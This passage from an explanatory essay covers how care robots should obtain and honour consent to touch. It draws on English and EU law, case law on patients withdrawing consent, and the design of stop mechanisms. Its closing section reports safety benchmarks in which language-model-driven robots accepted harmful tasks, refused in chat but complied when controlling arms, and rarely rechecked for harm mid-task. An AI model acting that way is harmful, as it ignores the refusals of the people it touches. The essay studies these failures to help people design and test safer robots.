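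Deciding how much evidence to keep is harder. Video of every bath would settle many disputes, but it would also mean storing footage of undressed residents, most of whom will never complain. The robot can instead record the question, the resident's answer, how she gave it and the time. If she agrees to sound recording, the robot can also keep a few seconds of audio around the answer until she or her family has had a fair chance to object. The log can also help with testing later.

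A care home can't rely on the logs that EU law already requires when a resident wants to know why a robot touched her. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions by certain autonomous machines to be kept for one year, and records of safety software versions for five years. Both exist only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the rules.

### Who answers for an unwanted touch

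Suppose Mrs Evans cancels her standing consent at noon, the update fails, and at two o'clock a robot gently washes her shoulders while she is dozing. The table shows her main options under English law.

| Claim | What she has to show | Who would answer | Does it cover a gentle wash without injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | An intended contact that she hadn't consented to | Whoever set the robot to wash her, probably including the care home | Yes |
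| Negligence | Carelessness that caused harm | The care home, its staff or the developer | Usually not |
| Product liability | A defect that caused death, injury or damage to property | The manufacturer | No |

Battery fits best because it protects her choice. The care home meant the robot to wash her, even if it didn't mean to ignore her. The home might argue that it reasonably believed she still consented, but that argument would be much weaker if the home knew that updates often failed.

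Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest how courts could find intent when the robot's software chose the contact itself. In their view, the law has never treated intent as simply a report of someone's inner thoughts. Courts routinely infer or impute it to allocate blame, so they could treat a machine's conduct as intentional without deciding that it has a mind. This is a scholarly argument that an English court may not accept.

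*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the best recent guidance on English law, but it covers only non-deliberate harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published it in July 2026. It isn't binding, although a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects it to be highly influential. Its main point about negligence is that "the robot did it" is not a defence. An AI is not a legal person, so an employer can't be vicariously liable for the AI itself, but can be liable for an employee who used it carelessly.

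Some organisations also owe duties that they can't hand to a supplier. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an NHS trust is unlikely to escape liability to a patient by blaming a defective AI tool, though it may be able to recover what it pays from the developer. A private care home could well face the same argument over a robot that washes residents.

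The developer may also owe the resident a duty directly. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, summarises the statement's example of a developer who should have known that its scan-reading software made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. A company would be in a similar position if it knew that its robot often missed refusals in slurred speech and didn't warn care homes. The statement also compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose choices usually don't stop an adult's carelessness from being a legal cause of the harm.

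Poor records can make any defence harder. If a claimant can't prove something because the defendant breached a duty, English courts may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that this could apply to a developer that failed to record inputs it should have. If the care home can't show what Mrs Evans answered, the court may be more willing to believe her account.

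Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, adds little unless the robot hurts someone. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 is hard to apply to pure software, but Clyde & Co think it could cover radiology equipment with embedded AI, which is similar to a robot. The Law Commission plans to review the definition of a product.

### Whether EU law requires a consent check

Haklidir compares four EU laws: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Machinery Regulation and the revised Product Liability Directive. Haklidir concludes that none deals with consent passing between robots, and that the Machinery Regulation doesn't require a robot to check that people have agreed to what it does. The GDPR has the most developed rules on consent, including the right to withdraw it, but they govern personal data. The Product Liability Directive now covers software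 and AI, but it applies after harm has occurred.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, supports this conclusion, though some of its provisions come closer than the paper suggests. Where relevant, certain autonomous machines must respond appropriately to people's words, gestures and expressions, and explain "what it is going to do and why". That is half of a good consent request, but the explanation is for "operators", meaning people who install, run, maintain, clean or move the machine. A woman being washed in bed by a robot falls into a separate category, "exposed person", though she might count as an operator if she starts each contact with her own button.

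Another provision protects exposed persons when nobody can ensure that the danger zone is empty before a machine starts. The machine must give a warning, and people must have time to leave or prevent it from starting. This gives them a chance to object, but the machine may start if they stay silent, whereas a consent check would require them to agree first. The regulation also requires manufacturers to address psychological stress from interacting with moving parts. An unwanted wash could cause such stress, but a manufacturer could try to reduce it with softer hands and a gentler voice, without making the robot ask permission.

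The AI Act won't fill the gap soon. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules, so the European Union must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object on behalf of European trade unions that nobody knows how completely the safeguards will carry over. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

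Even a complete transfer might not cover consent. The amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety component". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI used only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that mistakes a refusal for a yes before a lift could easily endanger someone, but if the same mistake leads to a gentle, unwanted wash, the manufacturer could argue that it endangered nobody. Software that judges from a person's face whether she is unhappy may face high-risk duties earlier, from December 2027, because emotion recognition is a listed use.

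Medical device law, which Haklidir's comparison leaves out, may apply if the manufacturer intends the robot to treat an illness or compensate for a disability. It requires researchers to get informed consent from people who take part in clinical investigations of a device, but this duty doesn't make the finished robot check for consent at each wash. Freshfields gives 2 August 2028 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices too. Under the European Union's transitional rules, if at least one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, the manufacturer can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly.

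None of these EU laws binds a care home in England or Wales, although manufacturers that sell in both markets will probably design for them. In either market, a care home that wants its robot to check consent, keep a usable record and honour a cancellation should write those functions into the purchase contract and ask for an indemnity in case they fail.

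## Stopping when consent is withdrawn during contact

A woman who agreed to a wash may want the cloth off her arm halfway through. She then needs the robot to notice and stop, and a good contract won't help her. Patients also change their minds during medical procedures, and the clinical rule is to stop as soon as it is safe, find out what is wrong, explain without pressure, and continue only if the patient agrees again.

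### What doctors do when a patient says stop

Medical Protection's advice for doctors, *Withdrawing consent*, applies the rule to a patient called Mr D. He finds a colonoscopy extremely uncomfortable and insists that it stop, just as the surgeon spots a suspicious-looking growth. The surgeon stops anyway and explains what he has seen. Mr D then agrees to more sedation and a biopsy. The surgeon had a very good reason to carry on for another minute, much better than a robot's reason to finish washing someone's arm. Medical Protection adds that doctors should tell patients that stopping won't compromise their care.

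The Department of Health gives similar advice. If an apparent objection is a cry of pain, as Ana suspected with Mr Rees, the practitioner may be able to reassure the person and continue with their consent. If stopping would put the person's life at risk, the practitioner may be entitled to continue, but only until the risk has passed.

When a person cries out, a robot should let go before it asks what is wrong, whether the cry means "stop" or "ouch", because pain may mean that the robot is injuring them. A nurse, by contrast, might keep hold of a patient's arm while asking what hurts. Which of the two the person meant matters afterwards, when the robot has to decide what to say.

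The GMC's *Intimate examinations and chaperones* (2024) requires doctors to watch for discomfort or distress and check whether the patient wants to stop, rather than wait for the patient to speak up. A robot could check during longer or more intimate contact by asking, "Is this still all right?" If the person doesn't answer, the robot should break contact, for instance by lifting a cloth off the skin, and ask again.

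In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), a woman began to hyperventilate during her second cerebral angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels in the brain, and asked the doctors to stop. The test later resumed with her consent and left her quadriplegic. She sued for negligence and battery, but the courts dismissed the claims because her consent to resume the test was informed.

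The judges held that a doctor must stop when a patient withdraws consent, unless stopping would seriously endanger the patient. The doctor may then ask whether the patient wants to continue, but must disclose any material change in the risks, or in anything else that could alter the patient's view of the drawbacks and benefits. The doctor must also prove that the patient understood the explanation.

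A stop ends the earlier permission. If Mrs Evans says "stop" and then "all right, go on", she is giving new consent, and she needs to know what has changed. If the robot stopped because its arm pressed harder than planned, it should tell her that before asking to continue.

### How clear a withdrawal has to be

The closest legal parallel to a machine that doesn't release someone who asks it to is *Coulter v. Thomas* (2000), a Kentucky case about an automatic blood pressure cuff. Shirley Coulter was having a growth removed from her eyelid when the cuff first inflated. She testified that it was extremely painful and that she said, "Take it off. I can't stand it." By her account, it inflated twice more before anyone removed it. The staff remembered two inflations in total and said she had complained that the cuff was tight, as patients often do. Coulter thought they ignored her because they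 had labelled her a complainer.

The nurse said she might have triggered an extra inflation, which was normal if a reading seemed unreliable. After a person asks it to stop, a washing robot could make the same mistake by going over a patch of skin again because its camera still detects soap.

The trial judge let the jury consider only negligence, and the jury found for the doctor and the surgery centre. Kentucky's highest court sent the case back for a trial on battery, although two judges disagreed. The court adopted a two-part test from a 1964 Georgia case, *Mims v. Boland*. Under this test, the patient's words or actions must leave no room for doubt that she has withdrawn consent, and stopping must be medically feasible without harming her. The second part was easy to meet because the staff had taken the cuff off during the operation without any complication.

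The Massachusetts Appeals Court adopted much the same test in *Zaleskas v. Brigham and Women's Hospital* (2020). Donna Zaleskas was dying of cancer and had severe pain in her leg, so her doctor ordered X-rays. The lead technologist promised her family that he would stop if she was in too much pain. According to the hospital's report of their complaint, her mother and sister waited outside the door and heard her wailing and begging for 20 minutes. The judges held that "stop", or words to that effect, could be enough to withdraw consent, but complaints of pain alone could not. They left it to a jury to decide what she had said.

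The technologist maintained that she never asked him to stop. When lawyers questioned her mother and sister more than five years later, neither could remember whether she had said "stop". The claim survived partly because her sister had emailed the family an account that night. A robot can make such disputes easier to settle by logging when each possible stop signal occurred and when contact ended.

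But a robot shouldn't wait for a withdrawal clear enough to satisfy these courts. In the Georgia case, the patient lost because asking to insert the enema tube herself wasn't a clear enough demand to stop. A care robot should stop if someone reaches for the cloth and says she would rather do it herself. Courts need strong evidence because they are deciding whether someone must pay damages, whereas a robot that lifts the cloth unnecessarily only wastes a few seconds.

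English law also contains the idea that it can be reasonable to continue a procedure when stopping would kill the patient, which would be dangerous in a robot. 39 Essex Chambers' *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* describes a woman whose heart test became an emergency when doctors found a blocked artery. She later argued that she had withdrawn her consent partway through. The judge found that she had proved neither that she withdrew consent nor that she had the capacity to do so after painkillers and sedation. He also found it reasonable to continue because stopping would have killed her.

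The danger to her life was a good reason for the doctors to continue. But the rule for Mr Rees, that doubt about a person's capacity is never a reason to discount their refusal, also applies when a drowsy person says "stop". When patients indicate that they want a procedure to stop because of pain or discomfort, Medical Protection tells doctors to respect that wish even if the patients lack capacity. A patient who is too sedated to withdraw her consent also can't renew it.

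### Noticing that someone wants to stop

People withdraw consent with their voices, their hands and the rest of their bodies, and every way of detecting this has gaps.

| What the person does | What can detect it | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Says "stop" or cries out | Microphone | Her speech is weak, the tap is running or her mouth is full |
| Presses a button | The button | She can't reach it or press it |
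| Pushes the robot away | Force sensors in the arm | Her push is too weak, or the robot has pinned her arms |
| Goes rigid | Resistance when the robot moves a limb | Her muscles are always stiff, or the robot is only wiping |
| Leans or pulls back | A drop in contact pressure, or a camera | She is lying down or strapped in |

Going rigid is the hardest reaction to interpret. Cold water and muscle spasms make people stiffen, but so does fear, and a frightened person may give no other sign. If a person stiffens while being washed, the robot should lift the cloth and ask what is wrong.

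Any one of these signals should be enough to stop the robot, although it needs two matching signals before it starts an intimate or forceful contact. Suppose the microphone misses 10% of withdrawals, the force sensors 20% and the camera 30%. These are invented figures, and they assume that the person uses all three signals and that the errors are independent. All three then miss the same withdrawal this often:

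0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000

If the robot instead waited for two of the three to agree, it would miss 98 in 1,000. Both figures would be worse in practice, because someone who lies still and whispers "stop" gives the force sensors and camera nothing to detect.

Stopping on any signal also causes more false alarms. The feeding robot built by Park and colleagues has a monitor that checks for anything abnormal, such as a loud noise, and pulls the arm back. The researchers made it less sensitive to avoid false alarms in their study of eight people with motor impairments. This was reasonable because an experimenter was always ready to press a stop button, but people at home won't have an experimenter.

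A better way to limit the nuisance is to keep each false alarm short. After a weak signal, such as a grunt or slight stiffening, a washing robot can lift the cloth a few centimetres and ask, "All right?" If this takes five seconds, ten false alarms add less than a minute to the bath. After a clear signal, the robot should end the contact and move away.

Some people will still find it maddening if the robot stops at every sound of discomfort. A woman with arthritis may say "ow" whenever anyone moves her, and want the robot to carry on unless she says "stop". She should be able to set it to carry on after particular sounds, but not after the word "stop" or a push.

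Canadian law on assisted dying has a similar limit. In some cases, a person who expects to lose capacity can sign a waiver allowing the procedure without final consent. According to the 2024 revision of the CMPA's *Consent* (2006), the waiver becomes invalid if the person later refuses or resists in words, sounds or gestures. Standing consent to a wash is less formal than such a waiver, so a person should also be able to withdraw it with a gesture, such as a push.

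### Being let go by HuggieBot

Hugging robots face the simplest form of this problem because they hold the person in their arms. An earlier HuggieBot let go when the person pressed a sensor on its back, but not everyone naturally put their hand in the right place. Block and colleagues gave HuggieBot 2.0 two ways to detect that someone wants to end the hug.

The first is for people who lean back or push against the arms. Sensors measure the torque, or turning force, at the robot's shoulders and elbows, and the arms open if it exceeds 20 newton-metres at any of these joints. The second is for people who let go. The robot's inflated torso has an air chamber at the back with a pressure sensor inside. The pressure rises when the person's hands press on the chamber, and the robot opens its arms when the pressure falls most of the way back to its resting level.

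How hard someone has to push depends on where she pushes, because torque is force multiplied by distance from the joint. At 40 cm from the elbow or shoulder, she needs this much force:

20 newton-metres ÷ 0.4 metres = 50 newtons

That is roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. At 20 cm she needs twice as much, although the squeeze of the hug may already supply part of it. Most healthy adults can manage this, but a frail person might not. The air chamber won't help her either if she never put her hands on the robot's back.

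HuggieBot's joints are hard to push open by hand while the power is on, so a person who wants to end a hug depends on the software to detect that. The arms of Park and colleagues' feeding robot give way when someone pushes them, which is a useful backup for any robot that holds people.

Thirty-two people aged 21 to 60 each tried eight kinds of hug with HuggieBot 2.0. In half the hugs, the robot let go when the person wanted, and in the rest it let go one second after its arms had closed. After each hug, people rated the robot from 0 to 10 on how safe, natural, enjoyable, intelligent and friendly it seemed. Letting people choose when the hug ended made no significant difference to any of the ratings, although 17 people said they preferred it.

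This doesn't show that release on demand is unimportant, because the timed hugs were short and gave people little chance to find out how it feels to want to leave and not be able to. People complained that these hugs ended too soon. "He didn't want to hug me!" one said. The 17 people seem to have liked being able to stay longer. They had also been told how to end a hug and knew about the emergency stop. They rated the robot as very safe throughout, so the ratings had little room to improve. The robot completed more than 850 hugs successfully, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly it let go or how often it missed a signal.

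### How far the cloth travels before it stops

Even a robot that detects every withdrawal needs time to react, and its arm keeps moving in the meantime:

extra contact = speed × delay

Suppose 1.5 seconds pass between Mrs Evans starting to say "stop" and the cloth leaving her skin. Cody, the robot that wiped people's forearms, covered about 28 cm in seven seconds, or 4 cm per second. A brisk stroke might move at 25 cm per second.

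| Speed of the cloth | Delay | Extra contact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm per second | 1.5 seconds | 6 cm |
| 25 cm per second | 1.5 seconds | 37.5 cm |

Six centimetres is annoying, but 37.5 cm is longer than most people's forearms. A stroke that long, starting at her wrist, would go past her elbow, where she had asked the robot to stop, or turn back and wipe the same skin again.

The 1.5 seconds might break down as follows, although the real figures will vary from robot to robot:

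| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| She says the word | 0.4 seconds |
| The software waits to be sure she has finished | 0.5 seconds |
| It recognises the word | 0.3 seconds |
| The command reaches the arm | 0.1 seconds |
| The arm brakes and lifts | 0.2 seconds |

The second stage is unnecessary. Waiting for the end of a sentence makes sense when the robot needs to understand a yes, but the robot can act on "stop" as soon as it hears the word. This cuts the delay to one second and the extra contact to 4 cm at the slow speed or 25 cm at the fast one.

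Touch can be faster still. HuggieBot's software reads its air chamber 45 times a second, or about every 0.02 seconds. If a washing robot took 0.1 seconds to recognise a push and, as before, 0.3 seconds to pass on the command and brake, the total delay would be 0.4 seconds. The cloth would travel 1.6 cm at the slow speed and 10 cm at the fast one.

Designers can also choose a maximum speed based on the stopping distance they will accept. If the cloth must stop within 3 cm near a wound and the delay is 1.5 seconds, it can't move faster than 2 cm per second. The robot can reduce the distance further by slowing down whenever she speaks, before the software has recognized her words.

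The calculation slightly overestimates the distance because the arm slows down while it brakes. But it leaves out the time Mrs Evans needs to realise that she wants to stop, which no designer can remove. When the robot is holding still, for example with its hand around her wrist, the arm doesn't travel any further during the delay, but she is held for another 1.5 seconds after saying "let go", which can feel very long.

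### Why freezing can be wrong

In some tasks, freezing a robot while it is touching someone can leave the person in more danger than before. Freezing is enough when the robot isn't touching anyone, and during a wash the robot only has to freeze and lift the cloth.

When someone presses stop, Park and colleagues' feeding robot moves its arm back to where the movement began, keeping the spoon level so the food doesn't spill. The robot normally places the tip of the spoon 4 cm inside the mouth. If it froze there, the person couldn't close her mouth or speak properly, and she might hurt herself by coughing or turning her head.

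The first few centimetres of that movement need the most care. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021) treated the mouth as a tube whose sides the food and fork must not touch. They also preferred paths inside a cone that starts at the mouth, widens away from the face and tilts downwards, out of the person's line of sight. They designed these limits for bringing food in, but the same limits would suit taking the spoon out. The spoon should come straight out and then drop below the face. If the person has bitten down on it, the robot should let its arm go slack, without pulling, and wait for her to open her mouth.

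If a robot is lifting a person when she withdraws consent, it shouldn't let go, because she would fall. Freezing is better, but it leaves her hanging in the robot's arms or a sling, unable to get away. The robot should put her down on something that will hold her. If she says "stop" just above the bed, the robot should put her back on the bed, even if its task was to take her to the wheelchair. If the wheelchair is closer, it can put her there, because that is the quickest way to end the contact.

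A person wearing an exoskeleton may say "stop" while one of his feet is in the air. If the exoskeleton's joints lock, he may topple over, and if they go slack, his knee may buckle. The exoskeleton has to put the foot down, usually with a shorter step than planned, and keep supporting him until he can sit. It should not take another step, because that would be a new contact, which he has refused.

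A razor at someone's throat is dangerous even when it isn't moving, because the person may swallow, cough or turn their head. The robot should lift it straight off the skin, since a sideways movement could cut them. The person may also push the robot away, so its arm should move easily away from the neck and resist any push towards it.

The table defines a safe state for each of these tasks, and for washing and hugging. The robot also needs a way to keep the person safe if the power fails, because without power it can't make the movement its software has planned.

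| Task | Safe state | Movement after "stop" | If the power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | The spoon is out of her mouth and below her face | Straight out, then down | The arm gives way but doesn't drop |
| Lifting | A bed or chair carries her full weight | Down to the nearest suitable surface | Brakes hold her, and a carer can lower her by hand |
| Walking in an exoskeleton | He is sitting down and can take off the straps | Foot down, stand, then sit | The knees bend only slowly, and a harness or carer supports him |
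| Shaving | The blade is off his skin, covered and out of reach | Straight away from the skin | A spring lifts the blade |
| Washing | The cloth is off her skin, and the bed supports her limbs | Cloth up, then any raised limb down | The arm doesn't rest its weight on her |
| Hugging | The arms are open, and she is standing by herself | Arms open as she takes her own weight | She can push the arms apart |

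The robot has to keep touching the person to reach some of these safe states. The clinical rule allows this because it requires staff to stop as soon as it is safe, which may not be immediately. But the exception covers only the movement that gets the person to safety. For example, a lifting robot must not straighten the person's nightdress while lowering them.

The robot should also tell the person what it is doing, because someone who has just said "stop" and feels the robot move again may think it is ignoring her. "Stopping. I'm putting you back on the bed" is enough.

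Before someone agrees to be lifted, she needs to know that the robot may take time to put her down. The GMC requires doctors to tell patients that they can change their minds at any time. The robot should do the same but mention the delay, by saying, "You can say stop at any time. It may take me ten seconds to put you down." Some people will refuse the lift when they hear this, and they are entitled to.

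### An emergency stop for someone who can't press it

Many robots have a red button that cuts power to their motors. It is for faults, such as an arm that moves the wrong way. It shouldn't be the normal way to withdraw consent, because the robot needs power to reach most of the safe states in the table. A person should therefore have an ordinary stop, which takes her to the safe state, and a separate emergency stop in case the ordinary one fails.

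The robot that Park and colleagues used has both. Its red button cuts the power, and springs in its arms help keep them from dropping quickly. For people who can't reach the button, the researchers put the ordinary stop on a tablet or laptop. While the robot is moving, a stop button fills the screen, so a click anywhere works. This design particularly suits someone who controls the pointer with her head, because she doesn't have to turn her head to aim with a spoon in her mouth.

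An on-screen stop button requires a click, and the command has to travel from a web browser through a server to the robot. If the wireless connection fails, the command may never arrive. The browser should therefore signal the robot several times a second to show that it is still connected. If the signals stop, the robot should go to its safe state without waiting for a command.

Some people find it easier to let go than to press. With a hold-to-run switch, the robot moves only while the person squeezes, so she can stop it by relaxing her hand. The robot also stops if she faints. The switch doesn't suit someone whose hand clenches in a spasm, unless squeezing too hard also stops the robot. Squeezing throughout a long bath is tiring, but the switch may suit a ten-second lift. A person who can't use her hands could instead keep the robot moving by blowing into a tube or looking at a marked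 spot.

Stopping a rehabilitation robot takes particular care because several machines may be supporting the same person. Suppose a man is relearning to walk on a treadmill, with a robot moving his legs and a harness carrying part of his weight. When he asks to stop, the belt and the robot should slow to a halt together while the harness stays tight. Releasing everything at once would make him fall, and stopping only the robot would let the belt drag his feet backwards.

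If someone can't reliably operate any switch, a carer should hold one for her. The carer will react more slowly than she would and may misread her, so this isn't a complete substitute. A useful rule is that anyone in the room can stop the robot, but only the person it is touching can allow it to start again. If she lacks the capacity to make that decision, the carer responsible for her makes it.

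### "Not there"

People often want to stop only part of what is happening. They may object to being touched in one place, to the pressure or to the robot itself. The CMPA mentions a Canadian case in which a patient forbade the use of her left arm but received an anaesthetic in it. The courts treated this as battery, even though she needed the anaesthetic.

When Mrs Evans says "not there", the robot has to work out which spot she means. By the time it has recognised the words, a slow cloth may be 6 cm further along, and a fast one may have moved from her forearm to her upper arm. If the robot rules out the place where the cloth is now, it will avoid the wrong patch of skin and may go back to the sore one. It should keep a record of the cloth's recent positions and look up where the cloth was when she began to speak.

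She also needed a moment to react, so the painful place may be slightly further back still. The robot should avoid a wide area around it and then ask, "Do you mean near your elbow?" If she can't describe the place, she can point to it, or the robot can avoid the whole arm.

If a robot is washing a woman's arm and she says "not there", it should lift the cloth and ask whether she wants it to wash the rest of her arm, because objecting to one area doesn't mean she agrees to the others. If she says yes, it can continue, avoiding the area she ruled out. If she just says "stop", the robot should end all contact, including contact under standing consent, because she hasn't limited her objection to part of it.

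Complaints about how the robot is touching her, such as "That's cold" or "you're pressing too hard", are less clear. They wouldn't be enough to withdraw consent under the American test, and she may only want warmer water. The robot should still lift the cloth, since it must do that to fix the problem. "I want Ana to do this" is a refusal of the robot, even if she still wants the wash.

### When the robot may ask again

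Once the person is safe and the robot has moved back, it can ask what is wrong, but it shouldn't ask for permission to continue in the same question. "Was that too cold, or shall we carry on?" pushes the person towards continuing before they have explained anything. The robot can instead say, "I've stopped. Is something wrong?", which leaves them free to answer or say nothing.

The same limits apply as after any other refusal. If she says the cloth was cold, the robot can warm it and ask once more. If she says she has had enough, it should not ask again. If she doesn't answer, it should cover her and call a carer. It may never restart because a timer has run out or because she seems to have calmed down.

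The robot also has to explain what will happen if it leaves the task unfinished. It could say, "There's still soap on your back, and it may itch. I can rinse it, Ana can do it at eleven, or I can leave it." This gives the person the facts and a choice. It should not say, "You'll get a rash if we stop now," which exaggerates the risk and mentions only one option. If the robot stops to let her decide but then frightens her into continuing, it has followed only the first half of the clinical rule.

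The Department of Health warns that pain, panic and shock can reduce a person's capacity to consent, so a yes given while she is still gasping is weak evidence that she consents. If the problem was a cold cloth, the robot can ask again as soon as it has warmed the cloth. If she was frightened, in severe pain or fought to get away, a carer should talk to her first and decide with her whether the robot should come back.

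A washing robot usually has less reason than Mr D's surgeon to raise the matter again after a refusal. The surgeon had found something new that could affect Mr D's health and was able to answer questions about it. Mr D was probably glad to be asked again. Someone with soap on her back may also regret stopping, which is a reason for the robot to try harder to finish, but it rarely has new information of that kind. If it notices something that could matter, such as broken skin, it should tell her and fetch a nurse, even if she has already said that she doesn't want any more washing.

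A robot that has stopped because of a possible fault must not ask to continue before someone has checked it. Mrs Evans might well agree, out of kindness or because she is cold, but she can't judge whether the arm is safe. The robot should tell her it may be faulty, then call Ana to finish the wash.

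## Testing whether a robot respects consent

A care home considering buying a washing robot needs to know how often the robot will touch someone who has said no. Demonstrations rarely show this, because the person in them nearly always says yes. Safety certificates, AI benchmarks and user studies provide some useful evidence, but none seems to measure what a robot does after the person it is about to touch refuses. For now, manufacturers and care homes have to test that themselves.

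### What safety standards cover

Four standards are likely to come up when a manufacturer describes a care robot as safe.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Main subject | Test of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots that aren't medical devices | Injury from contact, falls and faults, and physical or mental stress | None |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 (2025) | Industrial robots and the workplaces around them | Speed, distance, force, pressure and stopping | None |
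| IEC 80601-2-78 (2019, amended 2024) | Medical robots that help patients move or regain movement | Basic safety, and whether the robot performs its medical function | None |
| BS 8611 (2016, revised 2023) | Robots in general | Ethical risks, such as deception and loss of privacy | Guidance, but no pass mark |

ISO has been revising its 2014 standard on care robots, so a buyer should ask which edition a certificate refers to.

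Force limits don't test for consent, because a gentle wipe can still be unwanted. Tests of how quickly a robot stops are more relevant, but they usually start timing when someone presses a button or a sensor trips, not when a resident begins to say "stop". BS 8611 comes closest, because a manufacturer can list touching without consent as an ethical risk and explain how it will reduce that risk, but the standard is guidance and can't be failed.

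*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) argues that standards written for traditional automation remain essential for checking the physical results of an AI model's reasoning. Developers don't always promise that their models meet these standards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its robot models are designed to stop when people enter their working area, but that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A care robot therefore needs a stop function that works even if the AI model fails.

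### Benchmarks for robots run by language models

Many newer robots use a large language model, often one that also interprets images, to decide what to do. Researchers have built several benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, to check whether these models will carry out harmful instructions.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot as acceptable or unacceptable. Thirty-one of the tasks were harmful, and the researchers counted a model as unsafe if it accepted even one. HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one, so all four counted as unsafe. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids, although nothing in the instruction suggested that the owners had agreed. This task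 is the nearest thing to a consent test in these benchmarks, because Azeem and colleagues say that a robot should do it only after asking the person, or where it can otherwise be sure of permission.

The wording of the tasks also mattered. All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A consent test that labels a touch "unwanted" may therefore be too easy. The test should describe what the person said and did, and leave the model to infer the refusal.

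*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a much larger benchmark from Google DeepMind. A model reads about a situation or looks at a picture of one, then judges whether an instruction is undesirable. The researchers generated some of the situations from hospital injury reports and used human votes to label part of the test set. The best-performing model, which had a written list of rules to follow, agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time. Voting is a sensible way to decide whether a soft toy belongs on a hot stove, but not whether a robot may wash Mrs Evans's arm, because that decision is hers alone.

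ASIMOV has had two successors. ASIMOV-2.0 added videos and questions about the physical limits of particular robots. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, models did worse with video and action than with text, and none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's limits. ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026, measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a human for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A robot should likewise ask again when a person gives an ambiguous answer about being touched. But *ARC* points out that passing the benchmark doesn't certify a whole robot or settle what it may do in a particular place. Google's newest model is also better at stopping when someone comes too close, but that helps little with a washing robot, which has to be close to the person it washes.

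*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) is the benchmark closest to bedside care. It gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated patient room. One of the nine categories was inappropriate physical contact or abuse, such as pushing a patient forcefully out of bed. On average, the models broke medical ethics rules in 54.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for commercial models and 72.8% for models that anyone can download. Extra training on medical material made no significant difference overall, so buyers shouldn't assume that a medically trained model is safer.

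Nakao and Takemoto scored only the models' plans, which may poorly predict what a model does when it controls a robot arm. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none in its trials on a real robot.

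The timing of the refusals is more worrying for consent. Of 214 safety refusals on the real robot, only 12 came after the task had started, and in 11 of those the warning sign had been visible from the beginning. Sun and colleagues suggest that models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. A robot that washes people has to keep checking throughout. A woman shouting "stop" is much harder to miss than the label on a can, but a model that respects a person's refusal before a wash may still miss one during it.

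The newest benchmark, RoboRisk, does include hazards that appear partway through a task. *LEASH* (2026) introduced this set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, along with a separate safety layer that checks a model's actions. The layer reduced harm for all six models tested, and four of them caused no harm on the physical robot. These results are more encouraging than those of Nakao and Takemoto, who reminded the 17 worst models in the prompt to behave responsibly and lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Checks outside the model look like the better approach for consent too, although 13 physical tasks cover very little of what can happen during a bath.

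These benchmarks mainly test whether a robot will obey a harmful order, but consent problems usually involve a harmless order that the person it concerns refuses. A good consent benchmark would use pairs of cases that are identical except for that person's answer. For example, a carer tells the robot to wash Mrs Evans's left arm, and Mrs Evans says "go ahead" in one case and "not today" in the other. A model that does the same thing in both cases fails, even if its plan is gentle and sensible.

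Building such a benchmark needn't take long. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe free software for running physical trials. It records what the model observed, what it did and why each trial ended. They set up a safety test with a first model in under two days, and each further model took three to eight hours. Each model did each task 20 times, enough to reveal a common failure but far too few to rule out a rare one.

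### Why user studies are weak evidence

People who take part in experiments where robots touch them are unusually willing to be touched, which limits these experiments even though they seem to offer more direct evidence. No one refused in the HuggieBot 2.0 study, for example, and Block and colleagues acknowledge that some people might in a more natural setting.

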